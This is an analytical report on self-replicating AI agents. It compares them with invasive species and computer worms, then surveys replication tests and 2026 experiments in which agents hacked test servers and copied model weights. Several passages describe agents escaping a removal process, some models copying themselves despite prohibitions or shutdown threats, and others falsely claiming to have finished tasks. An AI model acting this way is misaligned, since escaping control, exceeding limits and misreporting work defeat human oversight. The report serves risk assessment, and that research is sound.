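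A correct warning about a sleeper, like one about a slow-spreading weed, can look like a false alarm for years. Sleepers are an even bigger problem for eradication, because a population is cheapest to remove while it is small and not yet spreading, which is also when people have the least reason to pay for removing it. A scaffold-only AI agent could become a sleeper if its copies barely survive on today's models but start to multiply when their provider replaces those models with better ones.

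Simberloff and Gibbons concluded in *Now you See them, Now you don't!* (2004) that the possibility of a crash is not a good reason to do nothing about an invader, except with the few species that have repeatedly collapsed by themselves. They reviewed reported crashes and found that several apparently spontaneous ones were probably caused by competitors that people introduced later. A species may also do lasting damage before it crashes.

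Researchers often measure a collapse by comparing a population's highest recorded level with a later low point, which makes collapses look more common than they are. Any population that fluctuates will have lower years after its highest one, even if its long-run average never changes. Stricter definitions avoid much of this problem, for example by requiring a fall of at least 90% within ten years that lasts at least three years.

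A population can recover even from a genuine collapse. On a small island the last individuals may die out, but elsewhere the survivors can start another boom. Similarly, if most copies of an AI agent disappeared, nobody could tell whether they would return without knowing why they had gone. They might return when computing became cheaper if they had run out of money, but not if they depended on a model that its provider had permanently withdrawn.

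## Computer worms: self-copying software already in the wild

Self-copying programs have circulated on real computers since the 1980s, and researchers have tracked some of them for years. A virus spreads when people share infected programs or disks, while a worm copies itself across a network without their help. Most of these programs run fixed code, whereas worms driven by AI models can change their approach when it fails. Viruses and conventional worms are still the closest precedent for self-replicating AI agents, because they also needed machines they could enter and whose owners did not remove them.

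### Few viruses ever circulated

For six years up to 1995, IBM researchers logged virus incidents among several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, reported that thousands of viruses existed for DOS, the operating system most PCs then used, but fewer than 10% had ever appeared in an incident. Ten viruses caused more than two-thirds of the incidents in the year to mid-1995, so well under 1% of viruses became common.

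That is roughly in line with the tens rule for imported species, but the two figures measure different things. IBM's total covered every virus that anti-virus researchers had collected, including some that their authors may never have released, so the share of released viruses that spread was probably higher. The IBM count could also have missed viruses that circulated only among home users.

In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, Kephart and White (1993) explained the failures partly with a model much like the founder model, in which an infected machine infects others at rate b and owners find and clean infected machines at rate d. A cleaned machine can be reinfected. Kephart and White thought many known viruses were below the threshold, with b less than d.

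A virus that is above the threshold and survives its first few infections spreads until it runs short of clean machines. When a fraction i of machines is infected, only a fraction 1 − i of the virus's contacts reach a clean one. Growth stops when new infections balance removals, at b(1 − i) = d, which gives i = 1 − d/b. A virus that spreads five times as fast as owners remove it should end up on 80% of machines.

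Whether a virus was above the threshold depended heavily on the computers of the day. Brain, first seen in 1987, spread when people started their PCs from floppy disks, and it faded once most PCs started from hard disks. Stoned, once the world's most common virus, declined along with the 5.25-inch disks that carried it. Jerusalem was among the most common viruses in 1990, but IBM saw it only once in the first part of 1995. Windows often would not start on a machine infected with a virus of Jerusalem's type, so the owner had to remove it.

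In 1994 the IBM group used this reasoning to forecast more incidents from boot viruses, which load when a computer starts and could usually live alongside Windows, and fewer from file viruses such as Jerusalem. By mid-1995 boot viruses caused nearly 90% of incidents, compared with around half several years earlier. This was a modest test because the trend had begun in 1992. But the group had also predicted that boot viruses that were still rare would become common, and at least two did.

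Anti-virus software does not explain these changes, because even old versions could detect every common virus, including the ones that were spreading. Within a company, though, good software and central reporting kept outbreaks small. Kephart and White suggested that this worked because finding one infected machine prompted staff to check the machines around it.

### How hubs can remove the threshold

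Real viruses persisted for years on a tiny share of the world's computers, which is hard to explain with the simple model. In that model, a virus settles at 0.1% of machines only if b exceeds d by about 0.1%. It would be a strange coincidence if many different viruses all had rates so close to the threshold.

In 2001 the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proposed in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* that some computer viruses persist because of how computers are connected. They first measured how long 814 viruses lasted in the reports of *Virus Bulletin*, a trade journal, between 1996 and 2000. Many disappeared within two months. The rest disappeared slowly, even though anti-virus firms usually had a remedy within days or weeks. Among the remaining boot viruses and viruses that infect documents, about 37% of the strains circulating at any given time were still circulating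 14 months later.

Their model uses a scale-free network, in which most machines have few links and a small number of hubs have very many. Let λ be the rate at which infection passes along one link, divided by the rate at which owners clean a machine. If every machine has k links, an infection persists only if λ is above 1/k. When the number of links varies, the threshold becomes:

λ_c = (average of k) / (average of k²)

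Squaring gives hubs a very large influence on the threshold. If 100,000 computers have ten links each, the threshold is 0.1. If 99,000 of them instead have five links and the other 1,000 have 505, the average is still ten, but the average of k² rises from 100 to 2,575, and the threshold falls to about 0.004. A hub has many chances to catch the infection and then passes it to hundreds of other machines, often including hubs whose owners have just cleaned them.

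In a scale-free network, the average of k² keeps growing as the network grows. In an infinitely large one, the threshold is zero, so even a very weak infection persists, though it may do so on very few machines. For a network with an average of six links per machine, the paper's approximate formula gives an infected share of about 7% when λ is 0.1 and 0.25% when λ is 0.05. Both infections would die out if every machine had exactly six links.

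This result assumes that the share of machines with k links falls off slowly enough, roughly as 1/k² to 1/k³. According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, infections behave just as they do in an even network only if the share falls off faster than 1/k⁴. The model also assumes that owners clean hubs no faster than other machines, which seems doubtful for a busy mail server with a full-time administrator. If administrators clean hubs much faster, the threshold returns. Hubs are also not the only possible reason why viruses spread slowly. White and colleagues had already shown that growth can be roughly linear when people mostly share software within small groups.

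But real networks are finite, and May and Lloyd pointed out in 2001 that this limits how many links a hub can have, which restores the threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated the threshold in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*. If the share of machines with k links falls off as 1/k^2.5, their formula puts the threshold for 10,000 machines at about a seventh of what it would be if the same number of links were spread evenly across the machines. For a million machines, it is about a thirtieth.

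The objection is therefore correct, but it changes little in practice. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, warns that models that assume even mixing can overestimate the threshold by a factor of ten or more. *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology* describes an exception, a highly structured class of scale-free networks that keeps a threshold even at infinite size.

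An AI agent that spread through people's contacts or shared accounts could therefore persist even if its copying rate seemed too low for it to survive in a test network where every machine had the same number of links. Hubs matter much less for a program that can contact any machine on the internet directly, as the next three worms could.

### Code Red: saturation within a day

The Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001 (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002, *Code-Red*). At one point it was infecting at least 2,000 machines a minute (Perrine, 2001, *CAIDA analysis of code.red spread*).

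Staniford and colleagues modelled this kind of growth with a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and levels off as the worm runs out of machines to infect. If I machines out of a vulnerable total N are infected, the number of new infections per hour is:

K × I × (1 − I/N)

Here K is the number of machines that one copy infects per hour when nearly all the others are still clean. New infections peak at a rate of K × N/4, when half of the N machines are infected. With a peak of 2,000 a minute and N at 359,000, K is about 1.3 per hour. At that rate, the number of infected machines would double about every half hour at first. Starting from one machine, the worm would reach half of the total after nine or ten hours and 99% after about 13, which agrees well with the recorded outbreak.

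Nobody could have organised a clean-up in that time. Moore and colleagues found that most victims were home and small-business users, although public attention had focused on large companies. They concluded that patching (installing updates that close security holes) could not stop such worms on its own.

The first wave ended because Code Red was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and start again on the first. Later strains followed, and Moore and colleagues cite an estimated total cost of more than 2.6 billion dollars. The outbreak's early speed was therefore a poor predictor of how long it would last. The IBM group had already noted in 1995 that the few worms that had spread across the internet had mostly disappeared within days, while slow-spreading viruses on floppy disks lasted for years.

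### Conficker: six years without its operators

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008. Microsoft had just released a patch for the security hole the worm used, but a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Infected machines looked for instructions every day at a changing list of internet addresses. In early 2009 Microsoft, researchers and the organisations that manage such addresses began taking over the ones on the list and directing the traffic to their own servers, a method called sinkholing, and the attackers lost control of most of the infected machines.

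Conficker did not need instructions to copy itself, so it continued to spread. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole's records to track it in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the seizure. National peaks ranged from one infected machine per 10,000 broadband subscribers to more than one per 100, with a median of about one per 1,000.

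Counting infected machines was difficult because many internet providers change their customers' IP addresses. A German address typically changed every day, while a Dutch one could stay the same for months. Counting addresses over a week would therefore have counted the same German machine several times and made Germany look far more infected than the Netherlands. The researchers avoided most of this problem by counting the different addresses they saw each hour and comparing trends instead of totals.

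After the peak, the number of infected machines fell by a nearly constant percentage each week. The decline was 37% a year in the median country, about 23% in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the seizure. If the worldwide total had fallen at the median rate since late 2010, the peak would have been about six million. At the same rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

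Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help people clean infected computers. The centres collected infection data, told internet providers which customers were affected, and offered those customers help. Asghari and colleagues expected infections to decline faster in these countries but saw no visible effect. The difference between countries with and without centres was small enough that chance alone would produce one at least as large about half the time.

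So few countries ran centres that the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. Staff of the German programme also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before their centre opened, which complicates the comparison. Most infected machines belonged to customers of ordinary internet providers, so the programmes were not targeting the wrong networks. Staff in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed Conficker data to those providers. The providers may not have acted on the data because the worm's operators had lost control of it, which made an infection seem harmless.

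Asghari and colleagues first tried standard epidemic models but abandoned them. Those models usually assume constant rates, which may be close enough over a few weeks but not over six years. The researchers instead fitted a logistic curve up to the peak and a steady decline after it. This describes the outbreak well, but in 2009 nobody could have predicted the decline without knowing how slowly people would clean up or replace their machines.

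### Mirai: one worm becomes many

Mirai, which appeared in 2016, infected home routers, cameras and other household devices that most people do not think of as computers. Its operators controlled the infected devices together, as a botnet, and used them to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traced Mirai over seven months, during which infections peaked at 600,000. *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* (Bursztein) describes how it temporarily crippled several well-known services in September 2016.

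Mirai used simple methods, which succeeded because the internet-connected devices it infected were so poorly protected. Computerworld notes that such devices often can't receive patches remotely and may be in places that are hard to reach. By 2017 there were 8.4 billion of these devices, so Mirai at its peak had infected fewer than one in 10,000.

That autumn, Mirai's creators published its code, which let other people change it and release their own versions. Antonakakis, April and their colleagues found these versions competing for the same devices. Publication in effect raised Mirai's propagule pressure, meaning the number and frequency of its introductions. Arresting one group or seizing one set of servers would no longer stop new releases, as is also the case with an open-weight model.

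| Worm | Machines infected | Time to peak | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (2001) | More than 359,000 in one day | Under 14 hours | Paused by its own code, then restarted; new strains |
| Conficker (2008) | Perhaps 6 million at the peak | About two years | Nearly a million left six years after its operators lost control |
| Mirai (2016) | 600,000 at the peak | Months | Many competing descendants after its code was published |

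The totals are only roughly comparable. Each study counted infected machines in its own way, and the Conficker peak is an extrapolation.

### Infected TV boxes in 2025 and 2026

Household devices are still easy targets, and many now arrive with malicious software already installed. In 2023, researchers discovered BADBOX, a backdoor in cheap Android devices, mainly TV boxes. Germany's information security agency sinkholed some of its main servers in December 2024, according to CyberInsider. HUMAN Security's *The BADBOX 2.0 Operation* reports that a successor had infected more than a million devices by March 2025, compared with 74,000 in the original operation. That July, Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put the figure at more than 10 million. Better counting may explain some of that tenfold rise in four months.

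In November 2026, HUMAN Security announced that it had disrupted a third version. *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (Zorz, 2026) gives no total for infected devices, but reports that the operation generated about 40 billion requests a day at its peak for advertisements that nobody saw. The operation also enrolled boxes in 11 networks that sell access to home internet connections. One of these networks advertises about 200,000 devices. Anti-virus programs detected almost none of the newer components.

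Another case came to light in the same month. *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals* (Arntz, 2026) reports that the manufacturer Videostrong built a backdoor into more than 1.3 million boxes and sold criminals access to them. Google also holds the manufacturer responsible, according to TechSpot's *Cheap Android TV boxes came with malware* (2026). In *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?*, Krebs (2025) found Walmart and Best Buy selling similar boxes, which relay strangers' internet traffic, for about 400 dollars.

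These botnets depend on new arrivals, so they are not established populations in the biologists' sense. Suppose shops sell two million infected boxes a year and each stays in use for five years. The number in use will settle at ten million even if no box ever infects another. The botnet will then last as long as the sales do, with a reproduction number of zero. Similarly, people who kept launching AI agents could maintain a large population of them even if each agent made fewer than one copy of itself on average.

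A TV box could hold a scaffold-only agent but is far too small for one that carries its own model weights. The number of infected household devices is therefore better evidence of how long people leave compromised equipment running than of how many machines could host an independent AI agent.

### What kept infections going

The supply of vulnerable machines mattered more than the worm's design. Across countries, the height of Conficker's peak correlated with the share of computers running Windows XP or Vista (0.55). Countries with less developed computing and communications also had higher peaks relative to the number of those machines. Asghari and colleagues suggest that users of unlicensed Windows may turn off automatic updates for fear of losing access, which leaves old security holes open. Infected machines disappeared more slowly than XP machines in general, so they were probably the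 ones people maintained least.

Owners seldom remove software they haven't noticed. Jerusalem declined because it stopped Windows from working, whereas the boot viruses that replaced it had few visible effects. The infected TV boxes play advertisements in a hidden window, and the owner unknowingly pays for the extra internet traffic. An AI agent that slowed its host or ran up a large bill would be more likely to be noticed and removed, as Jerusalem was. Running a model takes so much computing power that agents that carry their own model weights may struggle to stay hidden, unless they choose machines whose owners already expect heavy use.

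Public alarm can lead computer owners to notice more infections, at least briefly. In early 1992, news reports warned that a virus called Michelangelo would erase data on up to millions of PCs on 6 March. People rushed to buy anti-virus software, and reports of viruses rose to record levels. Users found another virus, Stoned, about three times as often as Michelangelo, which had never been very common. Reports of all viruses fell for a few months and then increased again. A sudden rise in reports of rogue AI agents could similarly occur because more people are looking for them.

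Cleaning a machine achieves little if the worm can get back in the same way. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the worm could soon reinfect it. If an owner restarts a camera once a month and the worm takes an hour to return, the camera is infected more than 99% of the time. Conficker also kept coming back in some company networks, where a few missed machines could reinfect the others. A patch permanently reduces the number of machines a worm can infect, so defenders gain more from closing a hole than from deleting copies.

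Rival malware can end one infection without making the machine safer. Mirai's descendants competed for the same devices, so one version could disappear because another replaced it. But infections can also share a machine. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's records with those of GameoverZeus, a more recent botnet, over six weeks in 2014. About 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker records. Changes in IP addresses could have inflated that figure. A day-by-day comparison still found a 6% overlap, even though each botnet had infected only a small percentage of broadband subscribers. Machines that had carried an abandoned, harmless worm for years were also likely to be vulnerable to dangerous new malware.

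## RepliBench and other tests of replication skills

Researchers learned how long Conficker and Mirai could last by watching them spread. Developers and governments want to assess AI agents before anyone releases them, so they test the agents' skills in closed networks. The results resemble the lists of traits that biologists compiled for fishes that had not yet reached the Great Lakes. Most of the tests measure whether an agent can make a copy of itself, and hardly any measure how long the copy lasts.

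### How RepliBench divides the problem

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench in April 2025. To design it, AISI adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to work backwards from a failure to the events needed to cause it. AISI concluded that an agent needs four abilities to replicate in the wild. It must obtain its own model weights, obtain money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and persist there, keeping its access and staying out of human control for extended periods. AISI then divided these abilities into skills it could test, which gave 20 families of tasks. Its announcement, *RepliBench*, gives the number of individual tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another.

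The agents work in a sealed environment that, where possible, simulates outside services such as cloud providers and payment companies. In one task, an agent must pass a simple identity check like those banks run on new customers. In another, it must install a model and an agent program on other machines in a network, and the testers then see whether the copy can repeat the task.

AISI tests the steps separately to find out what models cannot do. If every ability on the list is necessary, an agent that lacks one of them probably cannot replicate, and a developer can cite that as evidence of safety. AISI does not claim that a model which passes every task could carry out the whole sequence.

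Failing a test is evidence that an agent can't replicate only if replication requires the ability tested. An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't have to steal its weights. Code Red and Mirai spread by taking over other people's machines, so they didn't need paid servers. A person could also help with a step the agent can't do, such as opening a bank account.

### RepliBench scores up to 2025

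AISI tested seven models, mainly measuring the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. The best model had a better than 50% chance on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. An agent needs to succeed on only about 7% of single attempts to reach that level. Whether ten attempts are realistic depends on the consequences of failure. An agent can retry a sign-up form, but a failed attempt to copy guarded files may alert the people guarding them.

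The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and making cryptocurrency payments, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check, although AISI expected this to change because better image generators came out after the test. The models also struggled to get past realistic protections on model weights and to set up agents that would keep running reliably.

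Some low scores may not reflect a lack of ability. Models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or refused to continue because they noticed that the setting was simulated. A model that refuses for this last reason might behave differently if it saw no sign of a test.

AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results over time for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. The top five models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at installing themselves on machines and keeping their access. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete the steps in order while staying unnoticed. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would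 complete all four in only 13% of runs.

Those figures end in the third quarter of 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the figures are now better evidence of how fast the scores rose than of what current agents can do.

AISI's trends report defines self-replication as copying without an explicit prompt, but the agents in RepliBench receive instructions for every task. The scores therefore measure ability, not whether an agent would use that ability on its own initiative.

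### Copying on request

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University tested the copying process from start to finish. They focused on open-weight models, whose copies do not depend on a company's server, and told agents built on 32 of them to copy themselves into a second container, a sealed environment that behaves like a separate computer. Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten trials. The two best each succeeded seven times, and one whose model had only 14 billion parameters succeeded three times.

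OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own, more capable models could complete few of the key steps. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' tests did not bring out everything the models could do. In the Fudan task, the agents had to plan the steps themselves and find software that the researchers had deliberately left off the list of requirements. But they were given login details for the service that provided the second container, which came with a powerful graphics chip, and nobody tried to stop them. The 11 successes are therefore mainly evidence of one of RepliBench's four abilities, installation on a new machine.

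Some of the other 21 models may also have been able to copy themselves, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time will still fail all ten trials 35% of the time.

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades replication and persistence on separate scales from 0 to 5. The replication scale starts with copying a file and ends with managing copies across many systems. The persistence scale runs from a program that stops when its parent program does to one that survives in a computer's hardware. Eight models attempted five tasks each and passed 26 of the 40 attempts. No model got beyond level 2 on either scale, but SOCK has no tasks above level 2, so this is little evidence that the models couldn't go higher.

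No single task in SOCK requires level 2 on both scales. In one, the agent copies its program to a neighbouring container but does not have to run it there. In another, it sets a program to restart on a schedule, but only on the original machine, and that program can be a harmless script instead of the agent. A model could therefore pass all five tasks without producing a copy that works and lasts on another computer.

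SOCK also combines success, speed, stealth and use of resources into one score, in which one or two very low results can outweigh several successes. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but came last with a score of 7.58, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed only two and tied for first with 52.76. The number of tasks passed is a better guide to establishment, because an agent can found a population even if it is slow, but not if it fails an essential step.

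### Copying that nobody requested

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has studied whether agents are inclined to copy themselves by giving them a reason to do so without telling them to. It introduced the method in the July 2025 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, reports the fullest results. The February 2026 version of the framework adds a scenario with a threat of termination, but its figures are identical to those in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, so the two publications describe one experiment.

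Each agent runs as a service on a cluster, a group of machines whose software can start extra copies of a service with a single command. In the first scenario, requests overload the service and the agent has to restore it. Three copies are enough to do this. In the second, an automated process keeps removing copies, and the agent has to keep the service available. It succeeds if it starts a separate group of copies that the process does not touch. The researchers call this an escape, although the new copies remain in the same cluster.

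They ran 21 models ten times in each scenario, counting three models twice because they tested them with and without a reasoning mode. These are some of the results, as numbers of trials out of ten:

| Model | Overload: made a copy | Overload: made too many | Removal: made a copy | Removal: escaped | Removal: made too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
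| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Under overload, Qwen 2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 were equally able to copy themselves, but Qwen always made too many copies and Claude never did. Under removal, the pattern reversed. A single figure for a model's inclination to replicate would hide this difference between conditions, just as an average success rate for the dung beetle *Onthophagus gazella* would hide the difference between cold and warm sites.

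Qwen scored zero under removal even though it kept making copies. The February 2026 report describes the model repeatedly raising its original group to nine copies while the process went on removing them. The tally of excess copies seems to leave out those in the original group, so Qwen scored zero because it never found a way to make copies outside that group. Its score therefore reflects low ability rather than a lack of inclination to replicate.

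Making a copy is not evidence that an agent wants to spread, because adding copies is the normal remedy for an overloaded service and the removal scenario cannot be solved without it. Excess copies are more worrying, but they can result from poor judgement. In one trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet successfully started a new group, saw that the old one was still shrinking, apparently concluded that its remedy had failed, and started another.

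A better test of inclination is whether an agent stops copying itself when someone forbids it. Zhang and colleagues told four models in the overload scenario not to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini copied itself in two trials instead of nine. Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode off, still copied itself in nine. According to the paper's table, Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in all ten trials, but never more than necessary, although the paper describes the Claude models as complying perfectly.

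When the researchers added a warning that failure would lead to shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in three of ten trials instead of two. They see this as a concerning tendency to ignore restrictions when survival is at stake, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance. The models tested are also old by now, as the newest is from May 2025. The February 2026 report covers newer models, such as GPT-5.2, only in its chapters on other risks.

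### Persistence lasting minutes or hours

The tests use the word persistence for very different things:

| Test | What counts as persistence | How long testers watch |
|---|---|---|
| RepliBench | Keeping access to machines and staying out of human control | Until the task ends |
| SOCK | A program that outlives its parent program or restarts on a schedule | Until the task ends |
| Shanghai removal scenario | A service that stays available while a process removes copies | Until the trial ends |
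| Fudan | No separate measure; the copy has to answer a greeting | At most 40 minutes or two hours, depending on the model's size |

A Fudan trial ends once the copy answers the greeting, so it provides no information about the death rate in the founder model. By comparison, the Australian scientists last checked their dung beetles an average of four years after release, and researchers followed Conficker for more than five years.

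The Shanghai removal scenario comes closest to an attempt at eradication. It also tests whether a model changes strategy when its current one fails, an ability that Kinniment and colleagues listed in 2023 but that RepliBench does not treat as a separate area. Only seven of the 21 models escaped even once. However, the removal process does not follow copies into a new group, while a human administrator who noticed the new group could delete it too.

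### Replication in company safety frameworks

OpenAI used to treat replication as part of a broader risk it called model autonomy. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split that risk into three parts. One, AI self-improvement, became a tracked category, so OpenAI tests new models for it and must have safeguards ready before releasing a model that crosses a set threshold. Another, autonomous replication and adaptation, became a research category, which OpenAI promises to study further. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said its threat model for replication, meaning its account of how the ability would lead to severe harm, was not yet mature enough to track it.

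The tests described here support OpenAI on one narrow point, because a risk that depends on persistence is hard to call measurable when nobody measures persistence for longer than a trial. But an immature threat model is not evidence that the risk is small. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a LessWrong post, similarly objects that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is a doomed approach, especially for autonomous replication.

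OpenAI's definition is also narrow. To meet it, an agent must survive, replicate, resist shutdown, gain resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, without relying on abilities that OpenAI tracks separately, such as hacking. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A population of copies could therefore persist for years without meeting the definition. Blackburn and colleagues did not include harm in their stages of invasion for a similar reason.

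OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, partly returns to the subject. It sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. One example in the highest tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity despite active countermeasures. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

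Anthropic made a similar change earlier. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, would have required stricter safeguards for a model capable of various precursors of autonomous replication. In October 2024 the company replaced that threshold with a "checkpoint". A critic quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that reaching the checkpoint committed Anthropic only to a closer evaluation, and that the company had not explained its reasons. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* adds that the new policy did not discuss models that copy their own weights out of the company, apart from a remark in brackets about replication. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the February 2026 version as the most significant update so far.

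### The tests as trait screens

Judged as biologists judge trait lists, the tests mainly cover what an agent needs to produce a copy: money, machines, access to weights and the skill to install software. They cover much less of what would shut a copy down. SOCK's stealth score, which depends on how many events and alerts the copying triggers, is one of the few measures related to detection. Detection was among the best predictors of whether people could eradicate an insect.

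Environmental match, invasion history and the number released were the three predictors that held up across animals and plants. Even a perfect test of skills would leave them out, because all three depend on more than an agent's skills.

Replication tests also partly measure general ability, which ordinary benchmarks already capture. Pan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between a model's replication success rate and its score on a general benchmark, which means the benchmark score accounts for about half of the variation in success rate between models.

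The tests do not always rank models the same way. In the Fudan test, Llama 3.3 70B completed about a third more of the steps than the older Llama 3.1 70B. In the Shanghai overload scenario, the older model copied itself in seven trials and the newer one in none. Only Fudan's agents had instructions to replicate, which may explain the reversal, but a forecaster would still have to decide which result matters more outside the laboratory.

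None of these studies compares its scores with agents' survival outside a test. Kolar and Lodge knew the fate of 45 fish species in the Great Lakes, and Pheloung had 370 plants already growing in Australia. Without agents whose fate is known, nobody can calculate what share of dangerous agents a replication test would catch or what share of harmless ones it would wrongly flag. Positive predictive value is calculated from these two shares and the base rate, and all three are unknown for self-replicating AI agents.

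## Three experiments in which AI agents spread between machines

RepliBench scores the steps of replication separately, and the Fudan researchers gave their agents the login details of the machine they had to copy themselves to. In 2026, three groups combined the steps and let agents try to spread from one machine to the next on test networks. Palisade Research published its results in May, a team from the universities of Toronto and Cambridge in June, and Anthropic in October. Agents spread in all three experiments, but none of the groups measured how long running copies survive.

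### From 6% to 81% in nine months

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, each run used two sealed containers on a server with powerful graphics chips. An agent started in one container, and the other held a web application with a single weakness Palisade had planted. Palisade prompted the agent to break in, copy a model and its scaffold across, and start the model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

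The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task:

| Model | Runs | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | Made a working copy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 | 81% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 19% |
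| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 33% |

OpenAI's models improved too. GPT-5 never made a working copy in 47 runs, nor did GPT-5.1 in 85, but GPT-5.4 made one in 12 of 36. The percentages are rough because there were so few runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 18% for Opus 4 and from 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6, but chance cannot explain a gap that wide.

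All of the Claude models' progress between May 2025 and February 2026 was in moving a large model to another computer and making it run. Opus 4 already took control of the target every time, but it usually failed to copy the weights. Opus 4.5 copied them in most runs but rarely got the copied model to answer.

The most common criticism of the experiment is that the targets were too easy. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, comparing Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly thought the results might look far less scary in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. Palisade accepts much of this criticism. Its targets were easy and lacked the defensive software that real servers have, so the break-in rates are weak evidence about real networks. But once an agent controls a real server, installing a model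 there may not be much harder than it was in the test, unless somebody notices the intrusion.

The agents also didn't have to look for a target, because the prompt named it. Outside a laboratory, an agent would have to find servers that it could reach and break into, and that had graphics chips powerful enough to run the model. Palisade thinks this search is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild. In the founder model, the birth rate b is the rate at which a copy finds suitable machines multiplied by its chance of success on each one. Palisade measured only the chance of success. An agent that succeeds a third of the time but finds only one suitable machine a year would make one copy every three years on average.

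Palisade used general-purpose scaffolds and did not train any model for the task, which may also have kept the rates down. When a willing agent failed after the break-in, it was typically because a file transfer timed out or the model ran out of room for its working text. Someone who wanted the agents to succeed could probably fix both problems.

Refusals are harder to interpret. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs. Counting refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 15%. The lower rates are more suitable for forecasting the spread of unmodified models, since a copy that refuses to copy itself makes no further copies. But the owner of an open-weight model can train it not to refuse, so the higher rates are more suitable for forecasting the spread of a worm that somebody releases on purpose.

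### The best copiers cannot copy themselves

Opus 4.6's 81% success rate applies only to the first generation because Opus, like the other Claude and GPT models, installed the largest Qwen model instead of itself. That Qwen model succeeds only 19% of the time on the same target, so later generations would spread much less reliably.

Watkins, one of the outside experts in the Live Science article, thinks self-replication is not currently feasible for Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, because a model that powerful needs so much computing power. In Palisade's experiments, weaker models copied themselves and stronger models copied the weaker ones, which is compatible with this view.

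Palisade treats the closed models' results as a preview of what open-weight models will do when they catch up. Its data give this some support, since Qwen's 35-billion-parameter model went from no working copies in 25 runs to four in 31 from one version to the next. With so few successes, though, the difference could be chance. The 27-billion-parameter model is better evidence, because it matched GPT-5.4 while running on a single graphics chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour.

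### Across four countries in under three hours

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. It saved the state of a machine after a successful replication, started a new run from that state, and gave the copy a different target. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first target, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, again without refusals. With one attempt at each target, about one lineage in a thousand would succeed at all three.

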